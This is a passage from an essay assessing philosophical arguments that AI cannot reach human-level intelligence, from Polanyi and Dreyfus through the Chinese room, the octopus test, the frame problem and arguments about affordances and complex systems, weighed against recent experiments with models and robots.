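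Polanyi thought that such details could be discovered. He wrote that someone might find out how cyclists keep their balance, and that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. He added that these studies are always incomplete, because a pupil who has learned every fragment must still discover the knack of combining them. But if people can know how to do something without being able to describe it, a machine might also be able to do it without a description. Polanyi's examples therefore don't show a limit on machines without a further premise about how machines work.

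### Dreyfus's argument and Papert's reply

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus added that premise. He first attacked AI in *Alchemy and AI* (1965), and gave the fullest version of his argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In outline it runs like this:

1. Intelligent behaviour depends on a background, a sense of the whole situation that tells a person what matters in it.
2. This background consists of bodily skills and half-formed expectations. It is not a set of facts and rules.
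3. A digital computer can use only facts and rules that someone has made explicit.
4. So a digital computer lacks the background, and it will fail at tasks that need it.

Most of Dreyfus's evidence for the background comes from perception. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust to someone who thinks the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. People hear the same sound as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. The speech recognition machines of his day, which compared sounds with lists of features, became unreliable beyond somewhere between 20 and 100 patterns. Dreyfus concluded that people's sense of the whole determines what the parts are, so they don't assemble the whole from independently identified parts.

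He traced this ability to the body. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly. An experienced driver, in his view, has acquired a skill that adapts to situations the rules don't mention, rather than learning to follow the same rules faster. The New York Review of Books listed other abilities that Dreyfus thought no computer could imitate, including a dim awareness that some vague factor is relevant.

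Dreyfus's argument was about digital computers, and he did not hold the strong form of the sceptic's claim. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like those of a human being.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, replied in a 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. He especially mocked the claim that a computer could not control a mechanical arm well enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus repeated the claim more cautiously in his book, pointing out that the computer must finish its calculations before the ball arrives. MIT had built an elaborate arm by 1965, and Dreyfus also passed on a rumour that nobody had yet programmed it even to move.

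One of Papert's section headings is a good question to put to Dreyfus: "Can the Behavior of Computers Be Formalized?" Every step inside a computer follows an exact rule, but people may still be unable to write down a manageable set of rules for what the computer does as a whole. Dreyfus drew the same distinction for people. He wrote that science may need rules to describe a skilled performance, although those rules need not play any part in producing it. He did not consider that the distinction might also apply to computers.

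Papert was right about ping-pong. In the 1980s the engineer Russell Andersson built a robot at Bell Labs that calculated the ball's path in time to hit it back. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its robot had won 13 of 29 matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. Dreyfus also thought further progress towards a machine that takes dictation was unlikely, and smartphones can now do it. But he was right about the method he criticised, because engineers built the successful systems by training them on recordings, not by writing a list of features to check sounds against.

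### Writing common sense down

The best test of Dreyfus's claim that the background is not a set of facts is to try to write the facts down. In a lecture at the University of Houston, Dreyfus (1998) used a story about a birthday to show why this is hard. Janet is thinking of giving Jack a kite, but he already has one and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that the new kite, not the old one, goes back to the shop. A programmer might add the fact that people don't want two of the same thing, but that is false of dollar bills, marbles and cookies. These exceptions have their own exceptions, such as a person who already has too many marbles.

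Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, estimated that common sense would take about 100,000 facts. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to collect them in a project called Cyc. After 40 years it held 25 million entries, 250 times Minsky's estimate. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of a book by the computer scientist Peter Denning, gives these figures. Denning comments that even 25 million entries were not enough to make expert systems into experts, and concludes that experts owe much of their expertise to knowledge that nobody can state as a list of facts.

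That conclusion is too strong. We would also expect Cyc to fail if common sense consisted of a billion facts, or if its programs for using the facts it had were poor. But its failure is good evidence for a practical version of Dreyfus's premise, that nobody can write down enough common sense by hand to make a machine sensible.

Cyc is not evidence that machines cannot have common sense. Understanding the kite story depends on knowing what the word "it" refers to, and in 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of such puzzles. In one of them, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine must say which object is too big. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that by 2019 systems based on language models scored above 90 percent. Nobody had given these systems a rule about trophies or suitcases. Levesque's colleagues in this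 line of research, who co-wrote the paper, don't think the result means that machines have mastered common sense.

### Knowledge that nobody stated

A table in *Communications of the ACM* contrasts older AI, in which people coded knowledge explicitly, with present AI, in which the knowledge is spread across connection weights. Dreyfus's argument, as he first gave it, therefore doesn't apply to systems that learn from examples. Engineers write explicit instructions for the arithmetic and for adjusting the weights, but not for what a cat looks like. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, describes a network that Google trained on single frames from ten million YouTube videos. Nobody had labelled the frames or specified a category for cats, but one unit in the trained network responded most strongly to pictures of them.

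This also helps to explain Moravec's paradox. Babies recognise faces and voices long before they show any skill in reasoning, but *AI and Tacit Knowledge* (2021) points out that computers played chess before they could do either. Programmers began with tasks that people can explain. Machines became good at tasks that people can't explain only once they could learn them.

Dreyfus took neural networks seriously. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, describes two rival visions of computers, one using them to manipulate symbols and the other to model the brain. The 1992 edition of Dreyfus's book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, opens with a long discussion of networks. His objection had shifted from the machine's need for explicit facts to the problem of generalisation. Any two things are alike in indefinitely many ways, so something must lead a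 network to the similarities that people care about. He suspected that this would take a structure much like the brain's, and perhaps human needs and a human body as well.

This is a much weaker argument than the first, because it gives no reason why only a human body would do. Dreyfus's own account of how skills begin suggests the opposite. A person waves a hand at random, happens to touch something, finds that this satisfies a need, and follows the principle "Do that again." Reinforcement learning works nearly the same way, and it runs on digital computers.

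In 2007, Hubert Dreyfus said of his long quarrel with the field of artificial intelligence, "I figure I won and it's over", according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. He had won against programs whose knowledge people wrote by hand. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes how critics of today's AI cite him as a prophet, but his predictions were about those earlier programs, not language models.

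### Denning's representation problem

Denning revived the argument for the age of language models in *Turing's Mistake* (2026). Turing's mistake, in his view, was to suppose that intelligence can exist without a body. Denning names five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks elude machine learning:

- common sense
- daily interactions with other people and the environment
- feelings and perceptions
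- performance skills
- social and historical culture

He calls the obstacle behind all five the representation problem. A machine can compute only with data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form. He argues that machines cannot have tacit knowledge because we cannot encode it. We cannot explain how people hold it, and we do not know what to measure in their bodies to reveal it. His example is a virtuoso violinist who cannot explain to a pupil how to play that well.

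To "encode" something can mean to express it in words or symbols, or to store it in any physical form. The violinist cannot encode her skill in the first sense, but a recording stores the sound of her playing without describing it, and sensors could do the same for the movements of her arm. Machines need only the second kind of encoding. A network trained on such recordings might still play badly, but not because nobody can put the skill into words.

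Denning himself says that neural networks will form a "machine tacit knowledge" that people cannot understand. So he accepts that a digital machine can hold knowledge that nobody has articulated. He could reply that it is the wrong knowledge, and some of what he says supports this, such as his claim that a robot without a biological body cannot grasp how the musician feels. That may be true, but we cannot infer from it how the robot would sound.

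His claims about culture and context are easier to test. Denning also argues that machines cannot read the circumstances in which people use them, which he calls the context problem. He predicts that larger language models will not produce conversation indistinguishable from a person's. In a 2025 experiment, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a particular character, for the human 73 percent of the time. Five minutes with an ordinary judge is a much easier test than Guerzhoy's, which allows any context and expert questioners, and Denning could fairly say that he meant a test closer to Guerzhoy's.

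### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Robots are the most direct test of whether machines can acquire performance skills. To train a robot by demonstration, a person steers its arms through a task, such as folding a shirt, many times while cameras and joint sensors record the images and movements. A training program then adjusts a network until it produces nearly the same movements from the same images. No one has to explain in words how to do the task.

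Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, reported in April 2025 that robots using its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. In November 2025 it described a successor that learned first from demonstrations, then from people's corrections and the success or failure of its own attempts. Robots using this model folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the added practice more than doubled the robots' rate of work and roughly halved their failures. The company chose the tasks and made the measurements itself.

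Results are worse on a wider range of tasks. In 2025, Stanford researchers held the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition with 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, and supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The winning entry, built on π0.5, scored 26 percent, even with credit for partly finished tasks.

So Denning is wrong that performance skills "cannot be communicated to machines". Robots can learn some of them from demonstrations and improve through trial and error. But robots of this kind could still do far fewer kinds of household work than an ordinary adult, so the evidence does not refute the weaker prediction that physical skill will hold machines back for some time. It is also hard to tell how much of the gap comes from lacking a human body and how much from a shortage of training data. Enormous amounts of text already existed for training language models, while people have to record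 robot demonstrations one at a time.

Some defenders of tacit knowledge no longer treat bodily skill as a barrier to machines. Lowney (2026) reports in *The Rise of the Machine* that the sociologist Harry Collins thinks further research could in principle make explicit bodily knowledge and the skills that apprentices pick up. The only exception Collins makes is the knowledge that people have as members of a society. Lowney asks whether self-driving cars prove Dreyfus and Collins wrong and answers "Not really", because he thinks they identified important skills. But even an important skill does little to show that machines can't match people if a machine can acquire it.

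### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, an argument that no robot or chatbot could refute by performing well. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside push in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the characters by shape and follows the rules to push out other characters, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He carries out every step of the program, so a computer running it has nothing that he lacks and would not understand Chinese either.

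Searle is in the same position as the clerk who plays excellent chess on paper without knowing the rules. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of the machine, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still would not understand a word. His critics respond that a man who had memorised the rulebook might contain a second set of abilities he could not access, and that asking him in English whether he understands Chinese would not reveal them.

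The story also makes the program seem much simpler than it would be. A language model with ten billion weights needs at least ten billion multiplications for each token. At one multiplication a second, Searle would take more than 300 years to produce one piece of a word. Intuitions about a man with a rulebook may not apply to a process of this size.

Even if Searle is right, his argument sets no limit on what machines can do, because he stipulated that the answers are perfect. He also accepted that a machine could think. He held that brains are machines, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain would understand. In his view, those powers do not come from the program.

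### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020, but they also predicted a failure. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it's good at spotting statistical patterns. After a while it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, and it manages small talk well. Then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never encountered the things that "bear" and "stick" refer to.

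The story depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation, because it is given the language but not the intent. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors made the same point by calling language models "stochastic parrots". They wrote that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, without any reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning.

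The bear story has proved a poor prediction of behaviour, since present language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The internet, unlike the cable, is full of advice about bears, but this means that the octopus failed because it had seen too few messages, not because messages are the wrong kind of evidence. The argument also covers only text. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning from data that link words to something else, and many current models train on images as well.

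### What researchers find inside the models

Both stories leave out what the rulebook or the octopus would need to contain to produce good answers. A book that listed an answer to every possible conversation would be impossibly long. A shorter one would need rules for working out the answers, and that may require something that functions as a model of the subject. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies suggested a way to tell whether a system has tacit knowledge of a rule or only a collection of separate habits. If it has tacit knowledge, a single internal state causes all the responses that fit the rule. Researchers can look for such states in a language model and change them to see how its responses change.

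The simplest demonstration resembles Bender and Koller's octopus. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The data did not include the board or the rules, yet nearly all the moves the model predicted were legal. The researchers then trained a second network to work out the board position from the first network's internal activity, and it was right about more than 98 percent of the squares. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that suited the new position, which showed that its predictions depended on an internal representation of the board.

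In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used related methods on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated an internal representation of Texas as a step toward the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

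They also found a machine version of Polanyi's cyclist. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two processes side by side, one that estimated the size of the sum and one that found its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it wrongly said it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

Other results are less favourable to the models. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted them very accurately. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, the law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsense and changed from one set of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned shortcuts for predicting orbits rather than anything like Newton's law. The Anthropic researchers said that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

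These studies refute the claim that language models contain only statistics about which words follow which. They don't show that the models represent the world as fully or as reliably as people do. Unlike any text about the world, a list of Othello moves completely determines the state of the board. Bender could add that a representation of a board is still not a communicative intention. She would be right by her definition, but that distinction no longer predicts which questions a model will get wrong.

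### Performance and understanding

Dreyfus's argument, the bear story and Denning's claims about skills, culture and conversation are all about performance. Experiments can test these claims, and several of the claims have already failed at least in part. The Chinese room and Denning's remark about how the violinist feels are only about understanding.

Some recent critics have moved from the first kind of claim to the second. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) accepts that language models have by many measures passed Turing's test, and that ChatGPT can write the sonnet Turing asked for, but argues that they still lack something profound. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) responds to a *Nature* commentary in which Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks announced that general intelligence has arrived. Salvaggio objects that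 the commentary relies on functionalism, the theory that how something functions is what makes it a mind. Even if he is right, the machines may still be able to do everything the commentary credits them with.

Bishop tries to connect the two kinds of claim. He argues that computation cannot understand anything, and that this explains AI's errors. But if no program understands anything, then GPT-2 and GPT-3 both lack understanding, yet GPT-3 could reliably complete "Three plus five equals" and GPT-2 could not. A lack that both models share cannot explain this difference, and we cannot use it to predict which errors the next model will make.

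## Relevance, unforeseen uses and the argument from living organisms

Even if Cyc had succeeded and a robot held every fact of common sense, it would still have to find the few that matter at a given moment and ignore the rest. Some philosophers doubt that any computer could do this as people do, and some biologists think that only living things can.

### A robot makes coffee

The difficulty began as a technical nuisance in AI called the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A coffee-making robot, for example, might store its knowledge as sentences in formal logic, including "the cup is in the cupboard", "the cup is white" and "the milk is in the fridge". It might also have a rule that an object moved to a place is then in that place. If the robot puts the cup on the counter, it can deduce from the rule where the cup is now, but not that the cup is still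 white or the milk still in the fridge, because the rule covers only the new position of the object that was moved.

A programmer could add a sentence for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a robot with 100 actions and keeping track of 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 such sentences. It is better to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Ordinary logic cannot express this default because it never lets a new premise cancel an old conclusion. Researchers therefore devised logics that do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* judges the technical problem more or less solved.

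This lets the robot ignore nearly all its stored facts. After moving the cup, it updates two entries, the cup's position and the cupboard's contents, and leaves the rest alone. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. It is fast, but it leads to mistakes. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot's records will still place the spoon in the cupboard.

Philosophers ask how the robot could know that it should have checked for the spoon but not the date. Telling it to check only what is relevant doesn't help, because relevance depends on the task. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot if the robot is making coffee, and that the shelf is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. Dreyfus saw a regress, since the robot would have to recognise its context by some relevant features, and would need a wider context to tell which features were relevant.

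The philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon with the battery on it, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, which first separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, never enters the room because it is busy ignoring the thousands it has judged irrelevant.

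Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, says that philosophers' versions of the frame problem are only superficially related to the original. A logic with good defaults solves the original problem, but it would not have saved Dennett's robots.

### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor defended the view that much of the mind is a computer, but he used the frame problem to argue that this view cannot explain how people form beliefs in general. In outline:

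1. Anything a person knows could bear on a new belief. News of a burst water main, for example, bears on whether the coffee will be ready by eight.
2. What bears on the belief depends on the whole situation, so no rule fixed in advance can pick it out.
3. A computer must therefore either go through everything it knows, which takes too long, or consult only what some rule picks out, and risk missing what matters.
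4. People form sensible beliefs without doing either, so this part of thought is not computation of the kind that classical AI assumes.

Step 3 exaggerates how hard it is to search a large amount of knowledge. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", among several billion pages, in a fraction of a second. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't explain how a machine would work out that bananas and mandolins were worth looking up. On step 4, McDermott replied that people often fail to foresee the consequences of what they do, so perhaps they too use a rough rule that sometimes misses what matters. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how the rule determines what to consider.

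Language models draw such a boundary without anyone having stated it. Nearly all of them use a mechanism called attention. At each position in a text, the network calculates a score $s_j$ for every token $j$ up to that point and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

It then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 4 and 0, their weights would be about 0.98 and 0.02. In "The milk had gone off, so she drank her coffee", a high weight on "milk" can make "black" a likely next word. The scores depend on the text as well as on training, so the same word can matter a lot in one sentence and hardly at all in another. Each comparison takes so little computation that the network can examine the whole text without first filtering out what is irrelevant.

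Philosophers disagree about whether the frame problem arises for neural networks, because the problem is usually stated for systems that store knowledge as sentences. Attention doesn't provide the explanation Fodor wanted, since nobody can state the principle by which a trained network weighs one thing against another. But his argument was supposed to show that a computer could not weigh things well, and a computer doesn't need an explanation to do that, just as Polanyi's cyclist doesn't need one to ride.

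### Uses that nobody can list

In 2022 a computer scientist and two biologists turned the problem of relevance into an argument against artificial general intelligence. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, begin with affordances, a term of the psychologist James Gibson's for what an object or situation lets a particular agent do. People make screwdrivers to turn screws, but a screwdriver also lets someone open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Their argument, put into premises, is this:

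1. General intelligence requires improvisation, which means finding new uses for things in order to reach a goal.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another. An engine block's value as a paperweight does not imply that it will crack coconuts.
3. An algorithm works by deduction on a set of objects, properties and relations fixed in advance, which they call its ontology. It can combine these in new ways but cannot add to them.
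4. So an algorithm cannot find a use that was not already implicit in its ontology.
5. Organisms do find such uses. Caledonian crows, for example, solve puzzles that take several improvised steps.
6. So organisms are not Turing machines, and no algorithm can have general intelligence.

They compare a program to a box of Lego. The bricks allow an enormous number of combinations, but only those that the studs permit. If someone adds sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can define the possibilities in advance.

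They think that giving the program a body would not help. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it is using as a paperweight. By moving around at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But they see no way for the robot to know that this is useful and that being able to push the block to the left is not. Only the final step brings success, so the robot cannot tell along the way whether it is getting closer.

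The conclusion is close to the strong form of the sceptic's claim, but it applies only to algorithms. Roli and his co-authors do not rule out a generally intelligent machine built from living cells.

### Does a program need a list?

Premise 2 is plausible, but premise 3 is much less so. Roli and colleagues weaken it themselves when they describe how a program could find the coconut trick. The program would need three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is a listed use. With the same general rule, the program could also work out how to break a walnut on a kerbstone, another unlisted use. The rule also explains why hard, sharp corners are worth noticing.

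They could reply that someone still had to supply the properties. This is hard to maintain about trained networks, such as the Google network that formed its unit for cats without labels. Roli and colleagues discuss deep learning and answer that a network can only find correlations between variables its designers chose, in pursuit of a goal its designers set. But the variables of an image network are pixels, which can represent anything a camera can photograph. Human vision also begins with a limited number of light-sensitive cells, roughly 100 million in each eye. Either a fixed set of inputs amounts to a fixed ontology, in which case people have one too, or it doesn't, and premise 3 is false of the network.

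Programs have also found uses for objects that their designers did not foresee. In 2019 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train simulated players of hide-and-seek. It rewarded seekers for seeing hiders and hiders for staying out of sight, but gave no reward for using objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers had not known their simulation allowed.

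Roli and colleagues would say that the trick was implicit in the simulation. They make the same argument about Avida, a program in which digital "organisms" can evolve to feed on new things, but only on things the programmers made edible. The trick was implicit, but in the same sense that the coconut trick was implicit in the laws of physics before anyone tried it. If finding something implicit doesn't count as discovery, then people don't discover new uses either.

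### Not listable and not computable

The argument also moves quickly from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can handle them", which are different claims in the theory of computation. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a set is computable if some step-by-step procedure correctly decides whether any given item belongs to it. Nobody can write out all the even numbers, but checking the last digit shows whether a number is even.

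A program may easily find members of a set even when the set is not computable. For example, it is easy to write an algorithm that produces programs that eventually stop, although no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Similarly, the robot with the coconut needs to find only one use of the engine block that works, and does not have to judge every possible use.

A defender could object that uses are not like numbers, because it isn't clear what counts as one use. But the theory of computation doesn't apply to a set that vague, so it cannot show that the set is uncomputable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are open to the idea that life and thought go beyond computation, but they note that nobody has proved any physical process to be undecidable. The existing proofs are about mathematical models of physics, and all rely on some form of infinity.

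Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem. They argue that any formal model of an organism will leave out some of its behaviour, and that scientists can always extend the model to include that behaviour, but the extended model will leave out something else. Roli and colleagues accept, however, that the truths a formal system cannot prove seldom matter in practice. If the comparison holds, the same may be true of the behaviour that an algorithm misses.

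### Organisms that make themselves

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why organisms have the ability and algorithms lack it. Jaeger and colleagues borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, every problem is precisely defined. Organisms live in a large world, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and few problems are defined in advance. Before an organism can reason about anything, it has to turn a confused situation into a definite problem. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization and claim that every organism does it, even a bacterium. They argue that algorithms never face this task, because someone has already turned the situation into data for them.

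Jaeger and his co-authors trace the ability to autopoiesis, or self-making. A cell produces proteins and fats, some of which form its membrane. The membrane lets nutrients in and waste out, which allows the cell to keep making proteins and fats. Nobody gives the cell the goal of keeping this process going, but if the process stops, the cell dies. So some things are good for the cell and others bad, and a feature of its surroundings is relevant if it helps or hinders the cell's goals. A program doesn't have to keep itself in existence, and its goals come from the people who built it, so they conclude that nothing matters to it.

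They also argue that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization, because an organism's goals, its possible actions and its affordances continually change one another. A crow that learns to probe with a twig can reach grubs inside a log. Logs then become worth looking for, and so do better twigs. A blog review that shares the paper's title, *Naturalizing relevance realization*, finds three reasons in the paper's early sections:

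- What is relevant changes with the situation, so it has no universal definition.
- Any attempt to define it leads to a regress, since one must also define what is relevant to the definition.
- An algorithm can start only after someone has turned the meaning of a situation into formal symbols, and it cannot do that for itself.

The first two reasons count against a fixed list of relevant features, but a procedure can also take the situation as an input, as attention does. Mutual dependence is no obstacle to computation either. Ecologists routinely simulate predators and prey whose numbers determine each other. The third reason is better, because engineers do choose what a system's sensors record and what its training rewards. But evolution chose a bacterium's sensors, and Jaeger and colleagues don't think that this makes its goals any less its own. (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend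 a similar conclusion with arguments about complex systems.)

The review itself criticises the paper for considering only Turing computation. It suggests that life may be "hypercomputational", able to compute what no Turing machine can. This is a weak defence of AI, because it concedes everything the paper claims about existing computers, and nobody has built a hypercomputer.

### Mimicry and agency

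In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) proposes replacing the name "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". He defines an agent as something that acts on its own behalf, which excludes a self-driving car because it acts on behalf of its makers and passengers. He accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, but says they "will not surpass us in general intelligence".

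His definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals. By that definition, a machine could do every task people gave it better than any person and still lack general intelligence. His conclusion, like Searle's, therefore does not limit how well a machine could perform.

Roli and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They call it a "quite serious" objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing by observation. They answer that organisms really do maintain and repair themselves, and that their theory explains more than one that treats agency as input and output. Both points may be right, but neither is an example of something useful that the imitation could not do.

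Jaeger does make one claim with practical consequences, that a language model will never set its own goals. If he is right, people will always have to choose what machines work on. But they could choose something as broad as "find a cure for this disease" and leave the machine to work out the intermediate goals.

### People and models looking for new uses

The 2022 paper also states flatly that algorithms "cannot jury-rig". This is a claim about performance, so experiments can test it. Psychologists have long used the Alternative Uses Task, in which people name unusual uses for an ordinary object. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared 481 sets of uses for a brick or a knife written by people with 481 sets written by the language model GPT-5-mini. They represented the answers as points in a space where similar ideas lie close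 together, and measured how far each set departed from the clusters of common ideas. For a brick, the common ideas include building things and weighing things down. Grinding the brick up for dye is far from both, and stacking bricks to play "extreme Jenga" falls between clusters.

The human sets departed further from the clusters by an average of 1.3 standardised units, a large difference. The gap remained when the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with 66 different models, each supplying ten uses for a brick. The further a person's answers lay from those of the 66 models, the more original human judges tended to find them, so people were not merely producing more bad ideas. This link was weak, however, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

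So people as a group explore more widely than the models. This doesn't show that the models cannot find new uses, or that a typical person's answers are better. Moon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human answers were more varied but received lower ratings. They also suggest that the models' answers are narrower because models tend to produce likely continuations and because companies train them further towards the kinds of answers people prefer. Neither cause involves a fixed ontology.

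Models do worse when they have to get the physical details right. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, gave ten models about 14,000 household problems, each with a list of objects, their parts and the parts' properties. In one illustration, the tip of a key can open a sealed box because the tip is hard and sharp. On average, the models chose the intended object 51 percent of the time, but both the intended object and the intended part only 19 percent of the time. They did worse on rarer uses and when the list included more irrelevant objects. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) similarly warns that models may propose a plausible use without checking that the chosen part has the necessary properties.

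These scores are hard to interpret, because GPT-5.2 wrote both the problems and the intended answers, and a language model judged whether each intended answer was the best one available. When GPT-5.2 took the test, it gave the intended object and part only 18 percent of the time, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable alternatives. The main results also include no human scores for comparison. But the way Qian and colleagues built the test raises a difficulty for Roli's argument. According to premise 3, someone has to supply an algorithm with the list of uses, yet GPT-5.2 wrote the test's underlying catalogue of some 157,000 uses, many of them unconventional.

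A smaller experiment, *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025), did compare models with people. It used 20 new problems, so that models could not have seen them in training. In one, you must take a hot cake out of the oven without oven mitts. Each problem came with four objects: two that people associate with the usual tool but that would not work, one unrelated object that would work, and one irrelevant object. A hundred people in Britain averaged about 86 percent. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower than they did when it had to answer at once, but it scored 85 percent when it first assessed each object in writing. In a second experiment, adding five objects made the task harder for both people and models.

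The models had improved quickly. In the test that inspired this one, from Eunice Yiu and colleagues' *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), participants chose, for example, whether to use a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. Adults chose correctly 96 percent of the time and children 85 percent. Gjerde and colleagues report 76 percent for GPT-4. Yiu and colleagues took this as a sign that learning from text may not be enough for inventing tools. GPT-4o's result makes that explanation less likely, although the two tests used different questions and their scores are not directly comparable. Both tests are also easier than real improvisation, because the experimenters had already narrowed the choice to a few objects.

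Living things often miss new uses too, a failure that psychologists call functional fixedness. In a classic experiment by Karl Duncker, people had to fix a candle to a door, and many did not realise that the box holding the tacks could serve as a shelf. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) cites a study that found the same kind of failure in chimpanzees. So when a language model overlooks the tip of a key, that alone is not evidence that it did so because it is an algorithm.

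## Complex systems that no model captures

Roli and Jaeger think that organisms do things no algorithm could do. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue instead that engineers could never find the right algorithm, because human intelligence is too complex for mathematics to describe. They made the case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), and answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). Their argument goes like this:

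1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
3. Computers run only algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate, in software, the system that produces it in people.
5. So artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as intelligent as people or able to cope with the world about as well as they do, is impossible.

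The conclusion covers every machine that anyone could engineer, so this is the strong form of the sceptic's claim. But Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and their argument, unlike Penrose's, doesn't rely on non-computable physics.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict from explicit equations and rules. A clock is a logic system, however many gears it has. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems:

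- Their parts come and go, and new kinds of part appear.
- Different kinds of part interact in different ways, and a part's function can change.
- Several physical forces act at once.
- They are non-ergodic, a term explained below.
- Energy from outside keeps them from settling down.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- They are chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can lead to a large one later.

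Living things, according to the book, have all seven.

Landgrebe and Smith call a model adequate if engineers can use it to build something that meets a given set of requirements, so an adequate model can contain errors that don't affect those requirements. For example, nobody has an exact general formula for how three or more bodies move under one another's gravity, but as Simon points out, NASA's approximations were good enough to steer a spacecraft into an asteroid seven million miles away. Whether a model of a brain is adequate therefore depends on what someone wants to build with it.

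### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

A process is ergodic, for some quantity $X$, if the average of $X$ over a long time in one history equals its average over all possible histories:

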